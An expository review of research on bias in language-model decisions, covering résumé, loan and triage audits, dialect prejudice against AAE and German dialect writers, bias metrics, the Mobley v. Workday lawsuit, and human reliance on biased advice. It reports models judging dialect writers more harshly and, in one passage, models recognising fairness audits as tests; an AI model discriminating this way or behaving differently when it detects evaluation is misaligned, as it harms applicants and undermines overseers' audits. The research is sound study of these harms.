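The effect of a small error depends on how a company uses the score. Suppose a company sends every complaint with an anger score above 0.70 to a manager, and its classifier scores men's complaints 0.03 too high. The error changes the outcome only for men whose complaints should have scored between 0.67 and 0.70. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1, that is 3% of the men who complain. If many complaints score close to 0.70, it could be far more. If the company only uses the scores to calculate average monthly satisfaction, the same error doesn't delay anyone's complaint.

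## What simulated decisions show about allocational harm

In simulated hiring, recent language models mostly treat applicants with Black and white names alike, or slightly favour those with Black names. But they still judge people who write in African American English (AAE) more harshly. Some models also produce stereotypes about a group without giving its members lower scores for a job, so a test for one kind of harm can't replace a test for the other.

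In 2023, Katzman and colleagues wrote that people didn't typically use language systems to allocate opportunities or resources. Employers now use tools built on language models to extract skills from applications and match candidates to jobs (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026, *Can AI Judge You?*). *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) reports similar uses in housing, such as screening tenants' messages and summarising their applications. Researchers can therefore test something closer to an allocation than they could with the occupation classifiers of 2019. They invent applicants, change only a name or a way of writing, and ask a model whom to interview.

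### Whether bias metrics predict who gets a place

Most bias metrics compare all the scores a model gives to two groups, but an employer with two vacancies acts only on the top two scores. In *Do Prevalent Bias Metrics Capture Allocational Harms from LLMs?*, Cyberey, Ji and Evans (2024) tested whether such metrics predict who is selected when places are limited.

The researchers ran ten open models, with between 1.1 billion and 70 billion parameters, on two tasks. In the résumé task, they asked each model whether a candidate was a good fit for one of four jobs, such as financial analyst, and used the probability of "Yes" as the candidate's score. GPT-3.5 had written six résumés of varying strength for each job. The researchers added names that suggested a gender and one of four racial or ethnic groups, then simulated 1,800 rounds of hiring. In each round, eight candidates, one from each combination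 of gender and racial or ethnic group, competed for up to five places.

In the essay task, the models graded English essays by first-language speakers and by students from ten Asian countries and territories. In each of 1,200 simulated rounds, the highest-scoring writers got the places.

Cyberey and colleagues measured the outcome in two ways. The demographic parity gap, or selection gap, compares how often two groups win a place:

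selection gap = share of group A selected − share of group B selected

The equal opportunity gap is the same calculation for qualified candidates only. Group B was white men in the résumé task and first-language speakers in the essay task.

They compared these outcomes with four bias metrics. The average gap is the difference between the groups' mean scores. Earth mover's distance is another name for the Wasserstein distance that Huang and colleagues used for sentiment, and Jensen–Shannon divergence is a different measure of how far apart two sets of scores are. The rank-biserial correlation, which Cyberey and colleagues propose as a better alternative, compares every candidate in group A with every candidate in group B:

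RB = share of pairs that A's candidate wins − share of pairs that B's candidate wins

The table shows how closely each metric tracked the outcomes, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Metric | Résumés, all candidates | Résumés, qualified only | Essays, all candidates | Essays, qualified only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average gap | 0.13 | −0.02 | 0.89 | 0.70 |
| Earth mover's distance | −0.09 | −0.06 | 0.86 | 0.48 |
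| Jensen–Shannon divergence | −0.19 | 0.48 | 0.79 | −0.19 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.89 |

For résumés, the average gap and earth mover's distance barely correlated with the selection gap. The average gap's correlation stayed between 0.13 and 0.19 as the number of places rose from one to five. A company that used the common metrics to choose a model would often have picked one of the more biased ones. Every metric except the rank-biserial correlation also understated how much white women lost out to white men.

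Cyberey and colleagues conclude that common metrics "do not capture allocational harm". That is too broad, since the average gap did well on essays. They suggest that the difference between essays and résumés comes from how the scores were distributed. Essay grades were fairly evenly spread, while résumé scores were lopsided and had more extreme values, which matter a great deal when only a few candidates are selected.

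Two invented examples, each with two places to fill, show how an average can mislead.

| | Example 1 | Example 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Group A's scores | 9, 8, 5, 2, 1 | 9, 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Group B's scores | 6, 5, 5, 5, 4 | 8, 1, 1, 1, 1 |
| Average gap | 5 − 5 = 0 | 5.8 − 2.4 = 3.4 |
| Earth mover's distance | 2.4 | 3.4 |
| Rank-biserial correlation | (11 − 11) / 25 = 0 | (21 − 4) / 25 = 0.68 |
| Places won | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |
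| Selection gap | 2/5 − 0/5 = 40 points | 1/5 − 1/5 = 0 |

In example 1 the groups have equal averages, but group A gets both places. In example 2 the averages are far apart, but each group gets one place.

The rank-biserial correlation is also wrong in both examples, because it counts every pair of candidates, including pairs in which neither has a chance of a place. Its good results in the simulations are less surprising than they look, since it is calculated from the same ranking that decides who is selected. An auditor who knows how many places there are can simulate the selection instead of using the metrics. The number of places matters: if example 2 had a third place, it would go to group A and open a gap of 20 points.

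A selection gap isn't always unfair. If the candidates who scored 9 and 8 in example 1 really are the best two, group B has lost nothing it was entitled to. The equal opportunity gap accounts for this because it is measured only among qualified candidates, but somebody has to decide who is qualified without relying on the model's scores.

### Stereotypes and verdicts about the same speakers

Testing Crawford's claim that representational harm lies at the root of allocational harm requires measuring stereotypes and decisions in the same models. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) did this in *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in AAE and in standard English without mentioning race. One set paired 2,019 AAE tweets with standard English translations, such as "they be feelin too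 real" with "they feel too real". Another set used unmatched tweets, because people who speak different dialects also tend to write about different things.

The study measured stereotypes by asking models to complete sentences such as "A person who says [tweet] tends to be" and comparing the probabilities of adjectives. The adjectives came from studies, begun in 1933, of how Americans stereotype racial groups. GPT-4's top five for writers of African American English (AAE) were "suspicious", "aggressive", "loud", "rude" and "ignorant". When the prompt named African Americans instead, its top five were all flattering and included "brilliant". On average, the models' adjectives for AAE writers were more negative than those that people had chosen for African Americans in 1933.

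The simulated decisions also disadvantaged AAE writers. The models associated jobs less strongly with AAE writers than with writers of standard English, especially jobs that need a degree, such as psychologist or economist. In a hypothetical trial where the defendant's tweet was the only evidence, they chose conviction in 68.7% of cases for AAE and 62.1% for standard English. When told that the defendant had committed murder, they chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases for AAE and 22.8% for standard English.

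Hofmann and colleagues call this evidence of "substantial allocational harms", although they acknowledge that they constructed the tasks. It is better evidence of a risk of harm than of actual harm. No court would decide a case on one tweet, and a model forced to choose a verdict can use only the tweet's style and content. The job test is arguably another test of stereotypes, because it measures how strongly a model links a way of writing to job titles such as "psychologist". Job prestige also explained only about 19% of the variation in how strongly the models linked jobs to AAE.

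The study fits Crawford's claim but doesn't establish it. A model might have learned from its training text to link AAE to "lazy" and, separately, to convictions. To show that the stereotype produces the verdict, researchers would have to weaken the stereotype in the model and check whether the verdicts changed.

Larger models processed AAE better but showed stronger stereotypes about its speakers. Adding more AAE to a training corpus could therefore improve the service its speakers get without making a model's decisions about them fairer. Training on human feedback didn't clearly help either. GPT-3.5, which was trained this way, described African Americans much more favourably than GPT-3 did, but its associations with AAE were about as negative.

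### Dialect tests on newer models

The bias against AAE has persisted in newer models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short self-introductions written in both AAE and standard English. Every model labeled the writer hireable less often when the text was in AAE, by an average of 30.5 percentage points. The gap for whether the text sounded professional was 77.4 points, and 16 of the models also rated AAE writers as less intelligent.

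Fifteen pairs of texts is a small sample, and Törnberg made the AAE versions by applying a list of the dialect's features, so these versions may contain more of those features than people normally use. An AAE speaker applying for a job would often write in standard English. But the results were so consistent across models that chance is an unlikely explanation.

Törnberg's other experiment changed only a first name in a short biography, and the models' hiring judgments did not match their stereotypes. Eighteen of the 19 models rated people with Black names as less self-disciplined than people with white names, by an average of 6 points, but all 19 rated them as more hireable, by an average of 3.1 points. For Arab names, the hireability advantage was 7.6 points.

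Biased descriptions and biased decisions usually went together in *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects*, in which Bui, Holtermann and colleagues (2025) tested nine open models and GPT-5 Mini. Each model read passages by two writers, one writing in standard German and the other in one of seven dialects. In one task, the model assigned adjectives to the writers. In another, it made a decision about them, such as which job seeker should visit a stall hiring psychiatrists and which should visit one hiring farmworkers. The models associated dialect with being uneducated and also gave dialect writers the jobs that require less education.

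Friendliness was an exception. Germans tend to think of dialect speakers as friendly, but the models gave them unfriendly adjectives. In the decision task, however, the models' choices followed the human stereotypes on all six traits, so the adjectives would have predicted the wrong direction for friendliness.

Hofmann and colleagues found that models treated a group more favourably when the prompt named it, but results from newer models conflict with this. Bui and colleagues found more bias when the prompt named the dialect than when it only showed a sample. *Aligning to What?* (2025) used Hofmann and colleagues' method and found that all the models it tested also had unfavourable associations with African Americans when the prompt named the group.

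In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate the tweets and their translations on 12 traits. The models rated AAE worse when they saw both versions together than when they saw one at a time, and DeepSeek-V3's average effect rose by 52%. This would be a concern for employers who ask a model to compare candidates directly. However, other versions of Llama didn't consistently show the increase, and the study measured trait ratings rather than decisions.

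Abdullah and Orji tested adjectives that landlords and neighbours might use. They gave ten open models 260 sentences in AAE, standard English and two Nigerian varieties. Averaged over the models, AAE made negative adjectives about 3% more likely for a prospective tenant and 24% more likely for a neighbour. It also made positive adjectives such as "reliable" about 20% less likely for the tenant.

These effects are hard to interpret. AAE made both "dirty" and "clean" more likely for a roommate, which isn't a coherent stereotype. The shifts were also only modestly larger than those from changing a statement that someone likes red to say they like blue. Abdullah and Orji say they measured probabilities, not housing decisions.

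### Résumé audits

In the largest recent résumé audit, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) created 24,024 pairs of applications for entry-level US jobs. The applicants in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white name. For each applicant, fourteen models released between May 2023 and April 2026 output "yes" or "no" to a phone interview.

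Only pairs with different answers contribute to the gap. With GPT-3.5-turbo, the oldest model, only the white applicant got a "yes" in 953 pairs and only the Black applicant did in 443:

gap = (953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.12 percentage points

None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, although two of those results are no longer significant after correcting for the number of models tested. GPT-3.5 also favoured men over women, by 1.92 points. Of the 12 newer models that Gao and colleagues tested for a gender gap, ten favoured women and two showed no clear gap.

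The table shows some of the results. A positive gap favours white or male applicants.

| Model | "Yes" answers in race test | Race gap (points) | Gender gap (points) | Black–white pairs with different answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | 91% | +2.12 | +1.92 | 5.8% |
| Claude 3 Haiku (2024) | 25% | −0.35 | −5.80 | 9.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 42% | −3.01 | −0.84 | 15.2% |
| GPT-oss-120b (2025) | 13% | −0.16 | −0.68 | 11.7% |
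| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | 78% | −0.14 | +0.11 | 7.4% |
| GLM-5.1 (2026) | 65% | −1.60 | −0.67 | 5.9% |

Gaps in percentage points can be misleading when selection rates differ widely. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-3.5's gap is larger than the 1.6 points that a field experiment found among large US employers. But GPT-3.5 selected nearly everyone, so applicants with white names got only about 2% more interviews than those with Black names. In a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, a gap of about 3.2 points meant that applicants with white names got 50% more callbacks, because employers called so few people. GPT-3.5's disparity looks larger when measured by rejections, since it rejected applicants with Black names about a quarter more often than those with white names. It is therefore best to report each group's selection rate as well as the gap.

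An average gap near zero can also hide arbitrary decisions. GPT-oss-120b had almost no racial gap, but it gave different answers within 11.7% of pairs in which only the names differed. These differences nearly cancelled out, so neither group lost much overall. Still, an applicant who missed an interview because of their name would have good reason to complain. Some of the differences may be random, because models don't always give the same answer twice, even on settings meant to make their output repeatable.

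Gao and colleagues describe a reversal between generations of models, but they tested only one model from 2023. The models were given only the company, job title, location and date of each posting, so they couldn't compare applicants with the job's stated requirements.

Combining results for men and women can hide a penalty against one group. Roy and colleagues cite a large 2025 experiment by An and colleagues in which several models scored women's names higher and Black men's names lower.

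Roy and colleagues measured stereotypes and hiring scores separately, using four open models and 14 job descriptions from India. When asked to invent names for people in various occupations, the models gave only 8% to 11% of these people surnames associated with the Scheduled Castes and Scheduled Tribes, which make up about 29% of India's population by the paper's estimate. Almost none of the invented orthopaedic surgeons were women. But when the researchers put 80 names on each résumé, they found no significant link between the type of surname and the scores. As in Törnberg's test of names, a representational bias did not lead to lower scores.

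Scores still differed widely between individuals. For the same résumé with two required qualifications missing, GPT-oss-120b gave "Pooja Nadar", whose surname is associated with the protected groups, 55 out of 100 and "Pooja Duraisamy" 78. In other cases, the name associated with the protected groups scored higher. In a parallel test of US names, Nemotron-3-Ultra had 29 significant differences between groups and the other three models had none.

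### Loans and medical triage

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) extended this kind of test to loans and medical triage in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. For each of the three areas (hiring, loans and triage), they put 40 names on 12 profiles and had the models rate the applicants, rank them or make a yes-or-no decision. None of the 36 planned comparisons between white applicants and other groups was significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, when the models shortlisted 56% of applicants, the gap between Black and white names was −0.2 points, with a margin of error of roughly 0.4 points.

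They also checked whether their method could detect a bias. When they planted differences in the triage rankings, it reliably recovered the larger ones but not the smallest. For hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty as large as the one reported in an earlier study of charitable aid. For loans and triage, they could rule out a gap as large as that study's in ratings but not in rankings.

*AgentFairBench* (2026), which supplied the profiles, tests models that take actions such as approving a loan. Both studies of loans therefore rely on the same small collection of synthetic credit files, and their results are weak evidence about lending in general. Only four of the 34 results in *AgentFairBench* remained significant after correction, and the paper warns that its small sample could explain why there were so few. Its triage results are weaker still, because a clinician objected that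 triage sets priorities and doesn't turn patients away.

### Why the audits disagree

Audits that use names have often contradicted one another. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites one in which hiring emails favoured white over Hispanic applicants, though the result depended on the prompt. It also cites one with 750,000 prompts that found a preference for names typical of white women. The age of the models and the design of the tests each explain some of the disagreement.

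The contrast between names and dialect may come from how developers correct their models. Törnberg suggests that anyone can spot a model that scores "Lakisha" below "Emily" on the same résumé, so developers train models to avoid this bias and sometimes overcorrect. Bias against a dialect is harder to notice. This explanation is plausible, but Törnberg didn't compare models before and after such training.

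The form of the question also affects the results. Roy and colleagues removed three required qualifications from each résumé. Every model's scores out of 100 then fell for at least 13 of the 14 jobs. But when the question was whether to shortlist the candidate, yes or no, Nemotron shortlisted the weaker résumé less often for only two jobs. If a yes-or-no question can't detect missing qualifications, finding no gap between names with the same question is weak evidence that names don't affect the model's decisions.

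The effect of a small gap in scores depends on the cut-off, as in the earlier example of complaints sorted by anger. Suppose 50 white and 50 Black applicants are equally qualified, but a model gives every white applicant 85 and every Black applicant 84. An employer who interviews everyone above 80 would interview all of them. An employer who interviews only the top 20 would interview 40% of the white applicants and none of the Black ones.

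FairFund-Bench, the study of charitable aid, found that models favoured minority applicants when rating them one at a time but penalised some of them when ranking them side by side. Vohra and Ravikiran found no such reversal in hiring, loans or triage. They allowed ties and mixed strong and weak applicants, so part of the reversal in FairFund-Bench may have come from forcing models to rank nearly identical applications without ties.

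The order in which candidates appear can matter as much as their names. Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked the first-listed candidate 0.11 places higher on average, which was at least comparable to any effect of race they found. Roy and colleagues' models instead favoured whichever résumé came last. When the stronger of two résumés came first, two of the models picked it less than half the time. If an audit always lists one group first, the effect of order could look like discrimination.

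Models can also detect when they are being tested. When Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for names associated with different races, the models always declared a tie, and 89% of the time they described the request as a test of fairness or bias. They did the same when the applications differed only in a hobby, so the ties aren't evidence of a concealed racial preference. Such an obvious test doesn't show how the models would rank realistic applicants. When the researchers mixed applications of different quality, the models said without being asked that it was a bias test only 2% of the time.

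The wording of the job advertisement may change which group benefits. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) found that some models favoured non-white applicants when an advertisement used inclusive language, while advertisements that stressed cultural fit put these applicants at a disadvantage. An audit that used only one style of advertisement would miss this difference.

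The choice of comparison can also affect what a study finds. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) compared the same résumés with and without names. Some models scored the résumés lower when they had names, and others scored them higher. Comparing only Black and white names would not reveal this change if it affected both equally.

Some apparent bias comes from a mistake in the audit. In one of Vohra and Ravikiran's extra tests, Black applicants seemed to do 0.32 points worse when the researchers reworded the instructions, but the groups had received different applications. When they compared the same applications, the effect fell to about 0.01.

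### What a simulation cannot show

Name-swapping tests check whether a model treats otherwise identical applicants alike, but real groups of applicants differ in more than their names. A model that marks down anyone with a two-year gap in employment would treat a man and a woman with the same gap equally and pass the test, but it could still reject more women if more of them had taken time off to raise children. Whether that would be unfair depends partly on whether the gap predicts how well someone would do the job.

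Removing names from a résumé may not hide an applicant's demographic group. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* mentions an earlier study in which nine open models could infer applicants' demographic identity from the prose of résumés with identifying details removed.

Dialect tests have a different problem, because they use tweets, which are unlike most job applications. The bias against AAE might rarely affect polished résumés but matter more when software processes a tenant's messages or an applicant's chat with a recruiting assistant. Researchers would need samples of what people write in those settings to estimate how often the bias changes a decision.

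A company's product may also use a different model, prompt or cut-off score from the one in an audit, and a person may overrule its output. Cyberey and colleagues point to research suggesting that people rely more on a model's predictions in unfamiliar fields, so human review may not remove a bias. Researchers need records of what happened to real applicants to find out whether anyone was denied a job or a loan.

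## What is known from deployed systems and affected people

There is little direct evidence that a deployed language system has unfairly deprived anyone of a job, and the most prominent case still consists of allegations. In a hiring experiment, people who screened résumés followed biased recommendations closely. There is less evidence about effects on readers. In one experiment, stereotyped errors upset women but didn't measurably change anyone's beliefs or behaviour.

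### Mobley v. Workday

Workday sells software that employers use to collect and process job applications. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the company in February 2023 after more than 100 unsuccessful applications through its platform. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026), citing Reuters, reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, which the plaintiffs see as a sign of automated screening. Mobley's résumé lists Morehouse College, a historically Black college, so software could in principle infer his race from it.

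The case centres on language processing. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) quotes Workday's description of its Candidate Skills Match feature. The feature extracts skills from the job posting and from the applicant's résumé or application, compares the two, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". The plaintiffs also challenge Spotlight, which measures how well an application fits a job, and Fetch, which finds past applicants for recruiters. Spotlight came from HiredScore, a company Workday bought in 2024, according to the law firm Duane Morris' *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*. Workday's description doesn't specify what kind of model does the matching, so audits of chatbots may be a poor guide to it.

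| Question | State of the case in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Does the software process applicants' text? | Yes, by Workday's own account |
| Did it score the people who are suing? | Disputed |
| Do its scores put any group at a disadvantage? | Alleged, with no finding by the court |
| Did its scores lead employers to reject people? | Alleged; Workday says employers make the decisions |
| Can the law hold Workday responsible? | The court has found this plausible but hasn't decided it |

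The court's main rulings have addressed whether the case can go ahead. It rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed a claim of disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that disproportionately hurt a protected group. The law firm Akin Gump's *Court Allows Discrimination Claims Against AI Hiring Tool to Proceed* (2026) explains that the court also found it plausible that employers had delegated part of their hiring to Workday, which would make Workday their "agent". In May 2025 the court let Mobley notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim. That step required little more than plausible allegations, and its only legal consequence was the notice.

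In June 2026, Judge Rita Lin mostly refused to dismiss later additions to the lawsuit against Workday. One added claim is that the company's software can screen out people with disabilities through indirect signs such as employment gaps, according to Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026). Audits that only swap applicants' names would miss this kind of discrimination.

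The plaintiffs asked the court in September to let them sue on behalf of whole classes of applicants. On 10 November, Workday opposed this and asked the court to break up the group bringing age claims, which more than 15,000 people have joined. The hearing is on 9 March 2027. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises Workday's two filings. Workday argues that for the overwhelming majority of those 15,000 people "there is no evidence" that the AI features scored, sorted, ranked or screened them. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert gave no opinion on causation and couldn't analyse age because the plaintiffs' data didn't include it. This is only Workday's side, and the plaintiffs' evidence may be stronger than it suggests.

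### What a run of rejections can show

Mobley's record of rejections looks damning, but it is weak evidence of bias. According to figures that the plaintiffs attribute to a Workday witness, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday's recruiting software in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers. That is about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had this chance of success, independently of the others, 100 failures in a row would be extremely unlikely. For somebody with a 2% chance each time, they would be fairly ordinary:

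(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

(1 − 0.02)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.13

Discrimination could make an applicant's chances as low as 2%, but so could applying for jobs that were popular or a poor fit. We can't tell these explanations apart from the number of rejections.

Workday's main comparison has a similar weakness. Workday says that the plaintiffs' declarations describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from the 112 employers that had switched on a challenged feature and from nearly 500 that hadn't. We would expect some difference if the features were rejecting large numbers of people whom employers would otherwise have hired. But most applications fail anyway, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed in a few people's experiences. A better test would compare the scores of similarly qualified applicants from different groups, then check whether employers who used the scores hired fewer people from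 the lower-scoring groups.

A lawsuit can make a company hand over the records needed for such a test, which outside researchers rarely get, but it may still produce less evidence than it could. In an earlier order, *Order Requiring Plaintiffs' Counsel to File Reply Explaining Their Delay*, the court observed that the plaintiffs' lawyers seemed to have done little to finish gathering evidence for their class motion, which was due in two days.

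Even if the plaintiffs win, the case might reveal little about language models' training text. They allege that Workday trains its AI on information about employers' existing workforces, which could teach it to prefer people who resemble current staff. Workday denies this. If the allegation is true, the bias would come from past hiring and need not involve a web corpus or a filter like C4's blocklist. A court could also find a disparate impact without establishing whether any stereotype was involved, so the case is unlikely to test Crawford's claim that representational harm underlies allocational harm.

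Lawsuits are also a bad way to estimate how often such harm occurs. Claims Journal reports that there has been little litigation over employers' use of AI hiring tools, and that experts think this is partly because many applicants don't know when an employer has used them.

### When people see biased recommendations

Workday argues that recruiters and hiring managers, not its software, decide whom to reject. *People mirror AI systems' hiring biases, study finds* (University of Washington, 2025) mentions a survey in which 80% of organisations with AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review. Human review protects applicants from the software's bias only if the reviewers notice and correct it.

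In *No Thoughts Just AI*, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025) ran a résumé-screening experiment with 528 people. Each participant read a job description and the résumés of five candidates. Two were white men, two were Asian, Black or Hispanic men, and the fifth was an unqualified candidate included to disguise the study's purpose. Some participants also saw recommendations from a simulated AI system designed to be racially neutral, moderately biased or severely biased.

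People given neutral AI recommendations, or none, chose white and non-white candidates at equal rates, according to the trade publication HR Dive. People given moderately biased recommendations made choices that matched the bias, whichever group it favoured. Those given severely biased recommendations made choices only slightly less biased than the advice. Wilson and colleagues add that the advice could sway people under some conditions even when they thought it was poor or unimportant.

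The experiment is good evidence that the recommendations influenced people's choices, because the researchers controlled the recommendations and people chose evenly without them. It also weakens the argument that software isn't responsible for a decision if a human makes it. The experiment shows what would probably happen if real recommendations were biased, but it doesn't show that they are, and the recent résumé audits mostly found no penalty for Black names.

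The size of the effect on applicants depends on both the bias in the advice and how often people follow it. Suppose a recruiter must choose between equally qualified white and Black candidates, follows the software in a share *f* of cases, and otherwise chooses evenly. Then:

gap in choices = *f* × gap in recommendations

If the software recommends the white candidate in 60% of cases and the Black candidate in 40%, its recommendations have a gap of 20 percentage points. A recruiter who always follows them reproduces the whole gap, and one who follows them half the time reproduces 10 points of it.

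Real recruitment could amplify or reduce this. The participants had only five résumés to compare, while a busy recruiter might open only the applications marked "strong". But a recruiter who has to work with the person they hire has more reason to check the advice than somebody in an experiment. The candidates were also all men, so the experiment can't show whether people would follow advice biased against women.

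The problem may extend beyond hiring. Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions* reports that its results build on similar findings from experiments on medical diagnosis and on judging people's emotions.

### Whether stereotyped output changes readers

If representational harm works slowly by changing attitudes, people who see stereotyped output should eventually think or act differently. Wang, Bai and colleagues looked for such changes in *Measuring machine learning harms from stereotypes* (2024). The researchers included Su Lin Blodgett and Solon Barocas, one of the four people who first distinguished allocational from representational harm. They studied image search, but their design would also work for text.

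Researchers first asked 80 Americans which of 80 everyday objects people stereotypically associate with women or men. Only 13 of the objects, such as handbags for women and trucks for men, struck more than half of the people asked about them as stereotyped. Nobody reported a stereotype for keyboards, although an earlier study had treated a model's tendency to detect keyboards in pictures of men as a stereotype. Researchers who rely on their own intuitions may therefore count some errors as stereotypes that the public doesn't recognise.

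In the main experiment, 600 people imagined they were searching their own phone's photo album. Some saw the software wrongly detect an object stereotypically associated with a gender, such as an oven in pictures of women. Others saw the same error in pictures of men, or an error with a neutral object, such as a bowl in pictures of women. The researchers then measured people's beliefs and attitudes about gender and had them tag and caption new images, which is how many datasets get their labels. After correcting for the number of comparisons, they found no significant difference between the groups.

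The result is much stronger evidence against a large, immediate effect than against a small one. With about 200 people per group, an experiment like this would reliably detect only differences of roughly 0.3 standard deviations or more. Detecting a difference of 0.05 standard deviations would take more than 6,000 people per group, yet even a change that small could matter if millions of people saw the same output.

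Participants also saw the errors in a single short session and had known the stereotypes all their lives. Wang and colleagues think the effects are probably too diffuse and slow to detect in such an experiment, and recommend long-term studies. They may be right, but the claim about slow change remains untested. Researchers could test it by having two groups use chatbots that differ in how much they stereotype, then comparing the groups' attitudes after several months.

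Other studies provide some evidence that such changes are possible. Wang and colleagues cite research in which biased image results very slightly changed people's estimates of how many women work in an occupation. Another study found an effect for obscure jobs such as "peruker" (a wigmaker), about which people have few preconceptions. A model might therefore influence what people believe about unfamiliar groups more than it strengthens stereotypes they already know. The experiments that Fazelpour and Magnani cite also show that biased AI text can change readers' views, though on politics rather than social groups.

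The clearer effect was on how people felt. Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to rate from 0 to 9 how personally harmful they found different errors. Women rated errors that reinforced a stereotype about 1.1 points higher than neutral errors. For men, the difference was 0.2 points, too small to distinguish from chance. Everyone rated several kinds of error, so some may have guessed the study's purpose and adjusted their answers.

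Another study asked 300 people whether errors made them feel upset, irritated, ashamed or distressed. Women again reacted more to errors that reinforced stereotypes. Men reacted more to errors that violated stereotypes, particularly when software wrongly detected things like lipstick on a man. Wang and colleagues suggest that these men may have felt their masculinity was threatened, or that the reaction reflects transphobia, and they argue that developers should give this reaction less weight. Measuring effects on people, as Chien and Danks propose, is therefore not enough to determine which effects are unfair.

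These experiments can show whether an error causes a reaction and roughly how strong it is, but not how often people encounter such errors, because the researchers made up the search results. They covered only gender, and a sentence that openly insults a group might provoke a stronger reaction than a misplaced oven in search results.

### Speakers' ratings of replies to their own English

The people a chatbot replies to are probably the best judges of whether its replies are condescending. In *Linguistic Bias in ChatGPT*, Fleisig and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 messages in ten varieties of English, including African American, Indian, Nigerian and Jamaican English, and had native speakers rate the replies. They found replies to the less prestigious varieties more stereotyping, demeaning and condescending than replies to standard American and British English. They also thought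 the models understood messages in the less prestigious varieties less well. Stereotyping was a particular problem when the models imitated the writer's variety.

The ratings cover both quality-of-service harm (misunderstanding a message) and representational harm (talking down to its writer), which other tests usually measure separately. They are better evidence of how people perceive replies than a sentiment classifier's scores. However, speakers of different varieties may apply different standards, and people may write about different things in each variety, so a gap in ratings may not come entirely from the model. Stereotyping is especially hard to rate consistently, as Deas and colleagues found with their annotators.

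Both models are now obsolete. In Törnberg's tests, newer models rated people who write in African American English (AAE) harshly, but the writers might never see those ratings. A model could rate somebody as unprofessional and still reply politely. Researchers would need to repeat the speakers' ratings on current chatbots to find out whether this happens.

### What people report on Reddit

Experts wrote most lists of AI harms, so these lists may omit things that bother users. In *Move Fast and Mend Things* (October 2026), Rowe, Srivastava and colleagues tried to build a list from users' own accounts. They collected 5.7 million Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026 and used a Google language model to pick out 575,000 about harm from AI. The model then sorted these into 12 categories and 47 subcategories without an existing list.

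They compared the result with the MIT AI Risk Repository, a list of risks that experts compiled. The Reddit list fully covered 13 of its 24 categories, partly covered eight and missed three, which were abstract subjects such as the concentration of power. It also included several complaints that the MIT list lacked:

- Delivery drivers and paid data labellers described pay algorithms as unpredictable and manipulative.
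- Chatbot users grieved when a company withdrew or changed a model they had grown attached to.
- Office workers had to correct the output of AI tools that managers had adopted too early.
- People discovered that companies were using their data to train models and found it hard to opt out.

Pay was the most common subject among posts about bias and unfairness. Pay is a resource, but a pay algorithm causes allocational harm in the 2017 sense only if it treats social groups unequally. Many drivers seem to object that the algorithm is opaque and treats individuals arbitrarily, which would be a fair complaint even if every group earned the same. The grief and the extra office work fit the 2017 categories even less well. About 8,500 posts, or 1.5%, were about losing an AI companion, and their number jumped when OpenAI replaced or retired a popular model.

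Complaints about hiring were closer to the usual examples of allocational harm. People described one-way interviews with AI software as "dehumanising" and objected that nobody would explain the criteria or make suitable arrangements for disabled applicants. Others complained that automated moderation had wrongly removed their posts or banned their accounts, often with no way to appeal. Such complaints show what people experienced, but rejected applicants can't tell whether the software treated their group worse because they can't see how it scored everyone else.

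None of the 47 subcategories is named for stereotyping, demeaning text or erasure. People may still have complained about these, since their posts may have gone into a general subcategory on discrimination. Representational harms may also be hard to notice in a single conversation, since many appear only across a large number of outputs. More than 70% of the posts were about harm to the person posting, so the sample favours harms that an individual can recognise.

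The size of the dataset can give a false impression of precision. Rowe and colleagues checked 50 posts that the model had classified as describing AI harm and 50 that it hadn't. It was right about 35 of the first 50 and 49 of the other 50. If those rates hold throughout, only about 400,000 of the 575,000 posts describe harm from AI. The researchers report that the model found 97% of the relevant posts, but that figure comes from a sample with equal numbers of posts it had accepted and rejected. In the full collection it rejected about nine times as many as it accepted, so a 2% error rate among those would mean that it missed roughly 100,000 relevant posts:

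share found ≈ 400,000 / (400,000 + 100,000) = 80%

The 2% rests on a single mistake in 50, so the true share could be much higher or lower.

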